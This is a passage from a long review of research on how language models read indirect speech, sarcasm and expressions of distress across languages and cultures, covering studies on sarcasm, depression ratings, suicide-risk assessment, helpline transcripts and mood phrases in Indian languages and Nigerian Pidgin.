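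All five models date from 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes their performance as that of frontier models, which is misleading after two years of rapid progress. Newer tests also risk presenting the custom as too rigid. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) begins, "If you offer a Persian guest food, they will refuse." Many will, but even the native speakers in the earlier study departed from the expected reply in nearly a fifth of cases. An assistant that learned this as a fixed rule could keep pressing food on a guest who had already eaten.

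### Sarcasm in varieties of English

A model that recognises sarcasm in one variety of English may miss it in another. *BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of Google reviews and Reddit comments in Australian, British and Indian English. Native speakers of each variety labelled the texts for sentiment and sarcasm. In notes on the dataset, Srirag and colleagues say that the Indian texts contain more dialect features and more mixing of languages, and that models did worse on them.

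Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025) followed up with *Nek Minit*, which used 150 sarcastic texts from each of the Australian and Indian sets and 150 in American English. They asked two open-weight models whether each text was sarcastic and, if so, why. The models could also answer that they needed more context. The table gives the share of texts that the larger model, Gemma 3 12B, identified as sarcastic.

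| Instructions to the model | American | Australian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 70% | 59% |
| Question naming the country | not tested | 72% | 61% |
| Permission to search the web | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Five-step analysis of what the writer means | 100% | 94% | 91% |

Naming the country barely helped. Web search helped much more with Indian texts than with Australian ones, presumably because the model lacked some local facts.

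Gemma's errors lead to a different conclusion from its scores. With the plain question, it wrongly called 36 Australian texts sincere but only 18 Indian ones, so by this measure it misread Australians more often. It was more likely to signal uncertainty about the Indian texts, asking for more context on 43 of them and on 9 of the Australian ones. The test counts these requests as failures, but asking what the user means is good behavior when an assistant isn't sure.

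Every text in the study was sarcastic, so a model that called everything sarcastic would have scored 100%. The five-step analysis has the model separate genuine beliefs from pretended ones, which may also lead it to find sarcasm in sincere complaints. If a user writes "Great, another night without sleep," detecting the sarcasm matters less than noticing the lack of sleep. But someone who sincerely writes "I'm so grateful you're here" would not want the assistant to suspect mockery. The American texts also come from a different dataset, which could explain some of the gap between countries.

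Achi (2026) says in *The Register Gap* that Nigerians who switch from Standard English into Pidgin mid-sentence are often being sarcastic, becoming more emotional or expressing solidarity. Listeners need context to tell which. "You don try well well" is warm praise at a graduation, but a sarcastic complaint when said to a mechanic who has returned a car unrepaired for the third time.

This is plausible, but Achi does not test whether the switch helps anyone recognise sarcasm. The study has only 30 invented items, Achi alone decided the right answers, and the scheme is meant for a commercial media-monitoring product. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged irony correctly in 97% of the items where it applied, but identified the variety of English in only 33%. It probably relied on the descriptions of the situation, which were unusually detailed. People seldom give an assistant that much context, such as that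 the car is still broken, before making a sarcastic remark.

One of Achi's items gives the sentence "Dem don start again" ("they've started again") with no context. The correct response is that nobody can tell what the speaker intends. Few tests reward a model for recognising when the intent is unclear, though people disagree about irony even when they can read the preceding post.

### How much literal reading remains

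It is now mostly smaller and older models that read indirect speech literally. The leading models tested in 2026 understood most short indirect remarks in English, Mandarin and Korean, and their usual mistake with idioms was reading a literal phrase figuratively. The comparisons in Indian languages did not include leading commercial models, and the *taarof* scores are too old to show how current models would do.

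Larger models score higher, but mainly on simple items. The Llama models tested by Cao and colleagues had between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The largest scored 21 points higher than the smallest on constructed English items, but only 6 points higher on English dialogue and less than 1 point higher on Mandarin dialogue. Gemini 3.5 Flash's much better results probably come more from its training than from size alone, though Google has not disclosed its size.

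The form of the question also affects how literal a model looks. Multiple-choice items, unlike users' messages, include the right meaning among the options. Singh, Kumar and colleagues also gave models a remark and a statement, and asked whether the statement followed from the remark, contradicted it or did neither. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy fell from 86% on multiple choice to 43% on this task. When the right label was "contradiction", the models labelled the statement as following from the remark in 54% of cases, usually because they took the remark literally. Some of the right labels are debatable. If a teacher says that a pupil has conquered a fort by passing an exam, a careful reader might say that the remark leaves open whether the pupil owns a fort. But a drop this large is a reason not to treat a high multiple-choice score as proof that an assistant will notice a hint by itself.

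Test items also prompt the model to look for an indirect meaning by asking questions such as "What does she mean?" In ordinary use, a user may end a request to fix an email with "I'm fine, don't worry about me," and no question draws attention to the remark. A model that chooses the right meaning from a list could still ignore that sentence and return only the corrected email.

The smallest models may have more users than their scores justify, because they are cheap and run on limited hardware. Llama 3.2 3B understood 88% of the indirect requests in the constructed English items but only 37% of their Mandarin counterparts. A developer who tested such a model only in English could reasonably conclude that it understood indirect requests well.

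## Experiments that change only the culture or language of a case

Tests written separately for each language can differ in difficulty, so researchers also use matched cases. They take one message, change only its language or the writer's nationality, and compare the model's answers. If a model rates the same post as severe depression in English but mild depression in Chinese, the writer's circumstances can't explain the difference.

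A matched case can show that a model treats two people differently, but not whether it should. Suppose "I'm fine, don't worry about me" is usually true when people in one community say it and usually a courtesy in another. A model that interpreted it the same way for both speakers would look fair but misread one of them. To call a result an error, researchers need another standard, such as the judgement of readers from each community or clinical findings about how patients differ.

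Changing the language also alters a message more than changing the nationality does. A translation replaces every word and may weaken or strengthen the feeling expressed, whereas adding "I'm Japanese" leaves the rest of the message unchanged.

### Choosing symptoms for six nationalities

Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, used clinical research as their standard to test whether models reproduce the supposed Eastern emphasis on bodily symptoms. In each prompt, they told the model that it was a person with depression from one of six countries and asked it to choose its symptoms from a list of 14. Five of the symptoms were bodily, such as fatigue and disturbed sleep, and nine were psychological, such as depressed mood and guilt. They classed Japan, China and India as Eastern, and the United States, Canada and Australia as Western.

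The model had to choose one, three or five symptoms. Half of the prompts gave only the nationality, and the other half also told the model to "pay close attention to your cultural background". With GPT-4o and four small open-weight models, this made 30 settings. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times and calculated an alignment score for each setting:

A = P(somatic | Eastern) − P(somatic | Western)

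P is the share of the model's chosen symptoms that are bodily, averaged over the three countries in the group. A positive score matches the expected pattern. For example, when GPT-4o chose one symptom and had the extra instruction about culture, it picked a bodily symptom 73% of the time for Eastern personas and 38% for Western ones, so A was 0.35. Without the instruction, the shares were 64% and 67%, and A was −0.03.

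With English prompts, only 3 of the 30 settings had a positive score, and only GPT-4o's, at 0.35, was above 0.1. In the other 27, the models seldom reversed the pattern by much. The two shares were equal to the nearest percentage point in 12 of these settings and differed by five points or less in another 13. The models mostly described the same illness whatever the country. On average, they chose fatigue and depressed mood in about 60% of runs each, and loss of interest in about 40%.

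When no nationality was given, the symptoms the models chose for "a person with depression" closely resembled those they chose for both the Western and the Eastern personas, so the models showed no sign of treating a Western patient as the default. In English, they almost never chose suicidal thoughts for any nationality. Sakai and colleagues suspect that safety training suppresses the topic.

The researchers then wrote the prompts for the Eastern personas in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi. This raised the alignment score in 15 of the 30 settings, including all six for a small DeepSeek model. The score fell in all six settings for GPT-4o, and the overall change was not significant.

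Even the increases are hard to interpret. The Western personas still had English prompts, so their share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving only the change in how often the Eastern personas chose bodily symptoms. A model that chose bodily symptoms more often whenever it read Japanese, even when playing an Australian, would show the same gain. Giving the Australian persona a Japanese prompt would have tested this.

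The study's standard is also doubtful, since more than half of the depressed patients in Changsha had mentioned low mood without prompting. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that the East-West pattern may depend on how researchers ask. They still suggest that chatbots could emphasise bodily symptoms for users from Eastern countries, which would be a mistake if it does. If nationality is a poor predictor of what a particular patient will report, the 25 settings with small differences or none are closer to good behaviour than GPT-4o's 0.35.

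The larger problem is that choosing symptoms for an imagined patient tests a model's assumptions about groups, while an assistant needs to understand individuals. A model might correctly predict that many Japanese patients complain of fatigue and still miss what a Japanese user means by "I've been a bit tired lately".

### The same post in English and Chinese

Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing that. They had GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B read social media posts in English and in Chinese translation and rate the writer's depression as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. The models rated each version 30 times, and the researchers kept the most common answer.

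Overall accuracy was similar in the two languages, at 44.6% in English and 43.3% in Chinese for GPT-4o, and 44.7% and 41.7% for Qwen3. The kinds of error differed more between languages. GPT-4o underrated 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English, while Qwen3 underrated 46 only in Chinese and 17 only in English. GPT-4o also overrated 38 posts only in English and 19 only in Chinese.

GPT-4o therefore behaved as if it had a higher threshold in Chinese, with more misses and fewer false alarms. The effect was strongest for moderate and severe depression. Both models tended to overrate the milder posts, but less so in Chinese. A Chinese speaker with mild symptoms might therefore get a more accurate rating than an English speaker, while one with severe symptoms might get a less accurate one. But the models were wrong more than half the time in both languages, which is a bigger problem than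 the difference between languages.

Xu and Hu think the models may have learned attitudes to mental illness from their training text in each language. They gave the models questionnaires with statements such as "Depression is a sign of personal weakness." GPT-4o's answers were more stigmatising in Chinese than in English on every scale, and Qwen3's were on all but one. The models were also worse at detecting stigmatising remarks in Chinese conversations. Qwen3 detected 44.1% of them in Chinese and 54.7% in English.

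People show a similar effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presenting Information About Mental Health in a Second Language* describes a survey of 195 bilinguals in China who read about a person's declining health. Those who answered in Chinese were more likely to blame the person for being depressed, and less likely to pity them, than those who answered in English, but the language did not change which treatment they recommended. The models' attitudes may likewise be independent of their severity ratings, since Xu and Hu did not test whether one causes the other. Prompt language can also affect answers unrelated to illness. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports research in which models gave more relationship-focused answers to Chinese prompts and more individualistic answers to English prompts.

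Translation is another possible cause. If the Chinese versions sounded slightly calmer than the originals, lower ratings would be reasonable. A second translation method produced errors in broadly the same direction, though the size of the effect varied. The researchers also changed the language of the instructions and the post together, so the experiment doesn't cover English developer instructions combined with a message in the user's language, which many products probably use.

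Nobody asked Chinese readers to rate the translated posts, so it is unclear whether they would also have found them milder. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) wrote 100 emergency scenarios, translated them into 29 languages, and had both people and models judge how urgent each one was. People's ratings were consistent across languages. For one scenario that people rated as highly urgent in every language, a Llama 3.2 model's ratings ranged from "Not Urgent" to "Critical".

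That is a much clearer failure than anything in the Chinese study, because the human ratings rule out the idea that the emergency seemed milder to people in some languages. But Llama 3.2 officially supports only eight languages, so it may have been unable to read some versions. The human study was also small, and people who agree across languages about a flood or an injury might still disagree about a hint of unhappiness such as "I've had better weeks," which needs more interpretation.

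### Suicide risk and social emotions

Changing the nationality within one language avoids the translation problem. Levkovich, Shinan-Altman and Elyoseph did this in *Can large language models be sensitive to culture suicide risk assessment?* (2024). They gave ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 short descriptions of invented people from Greece, which has a low suicide rate, and South Korea, which has a high one. The models estimated each person's risk of suicidal thoughts, an attempt, a severe attempt, and death. ChatGPT-4 rated the South Koreans higher than the Greeks only for a severe attempt and for death. It also rated men higher than women on all four risks, but ChatGPT-3.5 did not.

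The researchers describe this as sensitivity to culture, but a model could produce the same result from two national suicide rates, without any information about how Koreans or Greeks talk about despair. The gender result looks cruder. In many countries men are more likely than women to die by suicide, but women are more likely to attempt it, so a model that raises all four risks for men is probably overgeneralizing from men's higher death rate. Both models are now old, and their successors may behave differently.

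There is some reason to use national rates, because they carry some information. Suppose that 1% of users in one country and 2% in another are at serious risk, and that a certain message is ten times as common among people at risk as among everyone else. The chance that its writer is at risk is then about 9% in the first country and 17% in the second. But a good assistant would ask a gentle question in either case, and the answer would tell it far more about the risk than the writer's country does.

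*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that models describe even Americans correctly. The study began with a survey in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans favoured emotions that connect people, such as friendly feelings and guilt, while European Americans favoured emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger.

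Six models answered the same survey while playing people from the United States, Mexico and Chile. All six gave the connecting emotions higher ratings for every group, including European Americans, the group they should imitate most accurately if English training data were enough. One plausible reason is that developers train assistants to be warm, and this warmth carries over into the characters they play. An assistant's standard for a normal emotional reply may therefore differ from that of every group, including Americans.

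The models also gave nearly the same rating each time, while people's ratings varied widely. An assistant with such a narrow idea of a group would find many ordinary members of that group unusual.

When the researchers replaced the Spanish prompts for the Latin American personas with English ones, all six models matched the human patterns better. In the *taarof* tests, by contrast, prompts in Persian brought models closer to Persian norms. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will follow a community's norms more closely when the conversation is in that community's language.

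### From a user's country to the right units

Playing a Mexican is also different from noticing that a user is Mexican and replying suitably. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* tested this with measurement units, using CAPRI, a dataset from June 2026. In one conversation, the user mentions buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer, and later asks what temperature a photographed thermometer shows. A model that infers the user is probably French should answer in Celsius. Other versions of the conversation change only the cultural details, using nine other countries. Further questions concern distance, speed, room size and price.

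With one such detail, the best model from each family named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two it was almost always right. Without any details, 30% to 60% of the units were correct, because models could guess from the picture, but this figure rose much more slowly as details were added. Telling the models to reason in steps closed the gap for the larger models but not the smaller ones. A Llama model often chose the wrong units even when the user named their country.

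The models' defaults were only partly American. When they had no clues and were willing to guess a country, they most often guessed the United States. They nearly always used dollars for prices, but they preferred metric units.

The gap between inferring a user's culture and using it probably also exists for distress, so a test of whether an assistant can identify where a user is from would overestimate how well it adapts. The remedy is less suited to distress, because being Korean doesn't determine what a person means by "I'm fine" in the way that living in France predicts using Celsius. A model that reasons in steps from the country to the meaning may only apply a stereotype more reliably.

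CAPRI also includes questions without a fixed answer, such as whether 6 p.m. is afternoon or evening. These are more like judgements about feelings. When the researchers replaced neutral details with a country's own, three of the larger models changed 6% to 9% of their answers on average. The dataset can't show whether the new answers suited the users better. Extra context can also hurt. For example, telling models which Reddit community a post came from made them miss more distress.

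### Support tailored to a culture

*Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (Liu, Arnaout and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that adaptation can help. The researchers collected 462 Reddit posts in which people from Arab, Chinese, German or Jewish backgrounds described distress and mentioned their culture. Readers from the same background marked the distress and the cultural references, such as family expectations or religious rules. Three small open-weight models then replied to the posts under different instructions, and OpenAI's o3-mini model scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives average scores for cultural awareness.

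| Instructions to the model | Aya Expanse 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply as a Reddit user | 3.37 | 3.12 | 3.24 |
| Play someone from the writer's culture | 3.51 | 3.26 | 3.61 |
| Follow guidelines for cross-cultural counselling | 3.69 | 3.30 | 3.49 |
| Use the readers' notes on the post | 3.59 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| All of these combined | 4.16 | 3.53 | 3.77 |

The combination scored highest for all three models. For Aya and Qwen, role-play alone raised scores less than the guidelines or the notes did, but for Llama it raised them more than either. Emotional support scores also rose, though for Qwen and Llama the guidelines alone scored higher than the combination. The gains varied by culture. On the German posts, the combination barely changed Qwen's cultural awareness score and slightly lowered Llama's.

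An automatic judge may score a reply higher just for mentioning culture, so the researchers also recruited two people from each background to choose the best replies. For cultural awareness, these readers preferred replies that used either the notes or the combination in all 12 pairings of model and culture. Both methods rely on notes that someone from the writer's community had already made. An assistant in ordinary use has only the message and would have to identify the important references itself.

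Two psychologists judged 200 replies. They agreed that 80% of the models' replies had not added to the writer's distress, compared with 28% of replies by Reddit users. They also considered 88% of the models' replies useful for training therapists, about half of these only after small changes. Because Reddit users are anonymous strangers who may be careless or unkind, the first comparison gives little evidence of whether cultural tailoring made the models' replies safer than their ordinary ones.

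Liu and colleagues did not ask the people who wrote the posts whether the replies helped. They also chose posts that mentioned culture openly. The hypothesis about indirect expression is mostly about users who hide both their distress and their background, and they would be a harder case.

### When adapting becomes stereotyping

*CompAIssionate Other* used matched cases to show that models attribute users' distress to the identities they disclose. The researchers took posts about distress or suicidal thoughts that had not mentioned any such identity and added one sentence, such as "I'm Muslim" or "I'm an immigrant". Other versions added "I'm White", "I'm a student" or nothing. The student version is a useful control because it separates the effect of disclosing a social identity from that of disclosing any personal detail.

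On the posts about suicidal thoughts, six models recognised the risk and offered crisis resources at similar rates for majority and marginalised identities. Checking only whether an assistant notices danger would therefore miss the unsupported explanations. For example, a reply to an immigrant who writes about a breakup might recognise their distress but attribute it to the strain of leaving home.

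Ignoring culture can also cause problems. Liu and colleagues point out that advice to cut ties with one's family may seem immoral where duty to family is strong, and that bluntly urging therapy may add to someone's shame. But an assistant can avoid both mistakes without guessing the user's nationality by asking what their family means to them or what kinds of help are possible.

Tailoring a reply to a person's culture can easily miss the person, as in an example from Liu and colleagues. A 17-year-old from Sudan wrote that he had anger issues, that stigma ruled out therapy, and that boxing might help. The adapted reply began "In Arab cultures, men are expected to be stoic" and suggested that he talk to a trusted relative or friend. That may well describe his surroundings correctly, but he presumably knew it already, and the reply didn't mention boxing. The ordinary reply said it was great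 that he had found something that helped. Advice on how to start boxing would have respected the circumstances he described without generalizing about Arab men.

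## Tests on what distressed people write and say in their own languages

The Chinese posts in Xu and Hu's experiment were translated from English, so they contained the hints and complaints that English speakers had chosen to write. To test how models handle other ways of expressing distress, researchers need material such as forum posts and helpline calls from distressed people using their own languages. They also need someone to judge how distressed each person was, and the studies differ widely in who made that judgment.

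### Indian and Western posts on Reddit

Rai, Shelat and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Mental Health Expressions on Social Media*, compared 1,200 Indian and 1,200 mostly Western users of Reddit's mental health forums. They identified the Indian users by the other forums those users posted in, checked this with a program that estimates location, and matched the two groups on estimated age and gender. They counted words and topics and calculated how strongly each was associated with either group, but nobody rated how distressed the users were.

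The Indian users asked for help more often, with wording such as "suggest" and "please help", and wrote more about exams, college and family. The Western users wrote more about symptoms, diagnoses and substance use, and used "I" and "me" more. Words for sadness were more typical of the Indian posts, and words for anxiety were more typical of the Western ones. Words such as "pain" and "sick" were also more typical of the Western posts, contrary to the claim that people in Eastern cultures more often express distress as bodily complaints.

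An Indian student who asks how to get through an exam could therefore be as distressed as an American who lists symptoms of depression. Rai and colleagues warn that models trained on social media may miss distress when people ask for advice instead of describing their feelings. But the student may also want the advice, so an assistant could help with the revision plan and then ask how they have been sleeping.

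Given one Indian user and one other user, a simple classifier could tell from their wording which was which about 85% of the time. Phrases like "from india" made this easier, but they have nothing to do with distress. The researchers also showed the topics to two clinical psychologists who practise in India. Both said that 16 of the 20 most typical Indian topics were common among Indian patients, but at least one said this of only 56% of all 109 Indian topics. The topics they didn't recognise included video games and programming. The researchers suspect that these come from isolated young people who never reach a clinic, but these topics may just reflect who uses Reddit.

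Seeking advice isn't a dependable sign of where someone comes from, either. *Unraveling the cross cultural differences in online expression of social anxiety* compared two weeks of posts from Reddit and the Chinese site Douban, and found that the Western users were the ones who mainly wanted advice and information. Achuthan, Khobragade and colleagues (2026), in *Mental health in digital microsystems across three Asian Reddit communities*, found differences within Asia as well. The Chinese posts in *MATCHA* (2026), a dataset covering several mental disorders, differed more from Twitter posts about the same disorders than posts about different disorders on one platform differed from each other. Its creators warn that the platform, the sampling or the language could explain this as much as culture.

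People sometimes supply the missing context themselves. *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Use of Online Mental Health Support Forums* found that users from three Asian countries mentioned their own country more often than users from mainly Western countries did. The Asian users presumably expected foreign readers, and some may mention their country to an assistant for the same reason.

### Depression classifiers in seven countries

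*The Role of Partisan Culture in Mental Health Language Online* (2025) summarises two earlier comparisons, which found that users in the Global South expressed less negative emotion and used fewer clinical terms. A program trained to recognise depression from Western posts might therefore miss it in these users.

In *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well classifiers could identify depressed people among 531 Twitter users who wrote mostly in English. They found 267 of these users by searching for phrases such as "I'm depressed" and keeping the disclosures that human raters judged to be genuine. The other 264 were a comparison group from the same seven countries. The researchers removed the disclosures, so the classifiers had to rely on the users' other posts. One classifier was MentalLongformer, a small language model for mental health text,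 which they trained separately on two older datasets.

The published scores are recall (R), the share of depressed users the classifier found, and F1, which combines recall with precision (P), the share of flagged users who really were depressed. Precision follows from the other two:

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

The last column of the table shows false alarms estimated from this, assuming each region had about as many comparison users as depressed ones.

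| Training data | Region | Depressed users found | Comparison users flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLPsych | Global North | 45% | 10% |
| CLPsych | Global South | 17% | 4% |
| Multi-Task Learning | Global North | 90% | 75% |
| Multi-Task Learning | Global South | 48% | 23% |

In the second dataset, the model found 90% of depressed users in the Global North and 48% in the Global South. It reached the higher figure by flagging about four in five Northern users, whether they were depressed or not, and it was no better at telling depressed users from others there than in the South. With the CLPsych data, false alarms were rare in both regions and the model still found far fewer depressed users in the South, so some of the drop does reflect worse detection there.

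The samples from single countries are too small to give reliable figures. The better-performing version identified five of the 15 depressed Nigerians. Classifiers identified between 10% and 68% of the 19 depressed Indians, depending on the classifier and its training data.

Some errors involved mixed languages. For example, a classifier mislabeled a user who wrote in English about feeling worthless and then switched to Filipino to wish for a long holiday. Everyone in the depressed group had at some point written something like "I'm depressed" in English, so the study can't show how often classifiers miss people who would never say so.

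### Eight datasets in six languages

In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) moved from small classifiers to large language models. They used eight existing datasets in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai, each with 1,068 to 33,436 texts, mostly social media posts. The models had to detect depression in four of the datasets and suicidal thoughts in the other four. Experts had labelled only half of the datasets.

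GPT-4o's F1 scores for detecting depression in posts ranged from 0.84 to 0.95, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.79 to 0.95, when the prompt told the models to attend to emotion and reason in steps. Both did worst in Spanish, even though it has far more digital text than Bengali, where Claude scored 0.91. The Spanish dataset may be harder or have worse labels. The small Ministral 8B never scored above 0.51 with the same instructions. All these models are at least a generation old. The larger two models' scores give no sign that models of this kind did poorly outside English, at least when asked directly whether a post showed depression.

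The researchers then ran every post through an automatic translator, into English and then back into its original language, such as Bengali. They repeated the test on these back-translated posts, without giving the models the English versions. Scores fell, but Raihan and colleagues report that they fell less in languages where the two translations preserved the text well.

The step-by-step scores of the two strongest models don't support this. GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 and Claude's by exactly 0.06 on all eight datasets. Yet on a similarity measure where 1 means identical in meaning, the Portuguese posts scored 0.86 and the Spanish ones 0.36. Such different degrees of damage to the text shouldn't lower a model's score by the same amount every time. Until someone explains the uniform drop, these figures are poor evidence about translation.

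### Calls to a Lebanese helpline

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) studied calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention line. Software at the helpline transcribed the Levantine Arabic and removed names, and the researchers received only the text. The risk labels came from a standard suicide risk scale that operators filled in during the calls. A call could be labelled "at-risk", for a wish to be dead or general thoughts of suicide, "high-risk", for suicidal thoughts involving a method, an intention to act or a plan, or both.

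The sample was 383 calls, of which 373 had usable at-risk labels and 297 had usable high-risk labels. A large language model translated the transcripts into English. The researchers then fine-tuned five models (trained them further) on four-fifths of the calls, once with the original transcripts and once with the translations, and tested them on the rest. The test set for high risk had 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk.

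| Model | High-risk calls found in Arabic | High-risk calls found in English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| AceGPT 8B (specialised in Arabic) | 6 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| AceGPT 70B (specialised in Arabic) | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Translation therefore did no visible harm, and it seems to have helped every model except the largest Arabic-specialized one. The best English model, Llama, scored 85 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for high-risk and other calls. The best Arabic model, AceGPT 70B, scored 81. Llama raised six false alarms and AceGPT raised three. With only 18 high-risk calls, this difference could easily be due to chance.

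The comparison also slightly favours translation because the researchers dropped 29 calls whose translations were incomplete or malformed. A helpline that relied on translation would still have to deal with those callers.

Fine-tuning mattered more than language. Before fine-tuning, AceGPT 70B answered "no" for every call in Arabic, so it classified 70% of all calls correctly but found none of the high-risk ones. Llama, also without fine-tuning, found 11 of the 18 high-risk calls in English. An assistant that hasn't been trained on a helpline's own calls is similar to these untuned models, though current assistants are much stronger than either.

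The at-risk category was harder to identify than the high-risk one, with a best macro-F1 score of 79 in both languages. Ma and colleagues explain that callers talk about a method or a plan directly, while milder suicidal thoughts sound much like the general distress common in helpline calls. This fits what one would expect if indirect speech is the difficulty, and the pattern also held in English translation. But the difficulty was mostly false alarms. In Arabic, AceGPT 70B found 74% of the at-risk calls and 67% of the high-risk ones, but it wrongly flagged 28% of the other calls in the at-risk task and 7% in the high-risk task.

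Because the operators go through their questions during the call, many transcripts probably include a direct question about suicide and the caller's answer. An assistant interpreting a hint usually has no such answer.

### Answers about mood in Indian languages

Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Lost without translation*, were much more pessimistic about text in its original language. They asked people, mostly mental health professionals, how patients would answer the question "How has your mood been for the past two weeks?" in each of four states: depression, a normal mood, elated mania and irritable mania. They collected 247 phrases in 11 languages spoken in India, including a few phrases in English. They labelled each phrase with the state the respondent had in mind, and nobody else judged the phrases.

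The researchers tested embedding models, which differ from the models behind assistants and don't write replies. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers. The researchers used a program to sort the phrases into four groups by their numbers, then checked how well the groups matched the four moods. A score of 0 means the match was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect.

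| Text | Embedding model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in native script | IndicBERT | 0.002 |
| Original, in Latin letters | Gemini | 0.003 |
| English, by Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages | Gemini | 0.11 |
| English, by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini | 0.60 |
| English, by bilingual psychiatrists | Gemini | 0.62 |
| The psychiatrists' English, turned into Chinese by Qwen | Qwen | 0.67 |

Shivaprakash and colleagues conclude that current models cannot meaningfully represent moods in Indian languages, but their results support a narrower claim. In the examples they list for native script, the phrases were grouped by language, regardless of mood. Hindi, Bengali, Assamese and Telugu phrases were in one group, and Kannada, Tamil and Malayalam phrases were in another. Language is the most obvious difference between a Hindi phrase and a Tamil one, so a program that can make only four groups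 will probably split on that first. Translating everything into English removes this difference, so the groups can reflect mood. A fairer test would sort the phrases within one language.

The native-script text also contained errors, because the researchers converted it automatically from Latin letters. For example, the software turned the Hindi *mann* (mind or heart) into a word meaning "honour". These errors can't fully explain the poor results, since the phrases in Latin letters did no better.

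Gemini 2.5 Pro, the kind of model that AI assistants run on, evidently interpreted the mood of most phrases correctly. When its English versions were sorted, 80% of phrases went into the right group, compared with 81% for the psychiatrists' versions.

Some phrases are too ambiguous for any reader to judge the speaker's mood from them alone. One respondent gave "All is well" as the answer of somebody with elated mania, and another gave "It's been very good" as the answer of somebody in a normal mood. An assistant that tried to tell these answers apart without the rest of the conversation would mistake a good fortnight for mania.

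### Why the results on translation disagree

The three studies used translation differently. Raihan and colleagues translated text into English and back, so their models got errors from both translations without the benefit of reading English. In the Lebanese study, the models read English, which was the main training language for several of them. The Indian study translated 11 languages into one, which helps a program sort the phrases whether or not it helps anyone understand them.

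The studies also used different translators. In the Indian study, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.60 when Gemini replaced Sarvam-M as the translator, with the same phrases and the same embedding model. Raihan and colleagues used an openly available system built only to translate. In the Lebanese study, the researchers translated the transcripts with a general language model with 72 billion parameters and discarded its worst output. There is no single answer to whether translation helps when its quality varies this much.

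A third difference is how much of the meaning a translation must preserve for the task. A caller's plan to take an overdose will still be clear in a clumsy translation. Translation didn't lower the best at-risk score in the Lebanese study either, though a vague wish not to wake up might be expected to lose more of its meaning. None of the three studies compared how a current assistant, without fine-tuning, handled the same person's words in the original and in English.

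Translation can keep the mood of a phrase but lose details that a listener would want. In the Indian phrase list, the translators rendered *mann* as "heart", "mind" and "spirits", and sometimes left it out. The Hindi sentence *mann udaas hai* is translated once as "My heart is sad" and once as "My heart is heavy". A Kannada phrase literally meaning that the speaker's head gets very hot became "I get very worked up". That translation is sensible, but it drops the bodily feeling, so an assistant given only the English couldn't ask about the heat.

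Translation into English also hides switches between languages. *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (Kandala, Kandala and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of Hindi sentences that include English words, such as *mujhe anxiety ho rahi hai* ("I'm having anxiety") and *mera mood off hai* ("my mood is off"). Someone who says "anxiety" may have learned the word from a doctor or the internet, or may find it easier to say than the Hindi word. Once the whole sentence is in English, readers can't tell that the speaker chose an English word over a Hindi one.

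Kandala and colleagues propose a database that would link such expressions across languages and to clinical terms, and keep several readings when experts disagree. They haven't tested it, but a developer who translates messages before assessing them could at least keep each original next to its translation, which takes little effort.

### Depression screening in Nigerian Pidgin

Another approach is to train a model on the community's own speech. Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026), in *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English*, collected 432 spoken answers from Nigerians aged 18 to 40. The prompts followed the nine items of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire; one, for example, asked people to describe their eating. A team of psychologists, computational linguists and native speakers rated each answer from 0 to 3 and noted what its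 idioms meant, such as "my head just dey heavy", which they took as low energy or mental fatigue.

After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 matched the team's rating 94.5% of the time, Gemma 3 4B 82.7% and Phi-3 Mini 71.8%. Psychologists and native speakers scored GPT-4.1's replies at 98% for cultural appropriateness and Phi-3 Mini's at 64%.

These figures are encouraging, but they come from a test of only 42 answers. Since 94.5% of 42 is 39.7, the accuracy can't simply be the share of correct answers, and Olufadewa and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. They also didn't test the models before fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 may already have understood Pidgin well, in which case the fine-tuning added little.

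The rating covers one answer at a time, so the 94.5% doesn't show what share of depressed people the model recognised. To find that out, the researchers would have to compare its total scores with clinical interviews.

### Simulated patients

Real conversations with distressed people are scarce and private, so some researchers have language models play patients. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) tried to create American, Chinese, Indian and Bangladeshi versions of 12 simulated patients by changing only the nationality and language in the prompt. Each patient's life history, symptoms and scores on a standard depression questionnaire stayed the same, and the prompt always described them in English.

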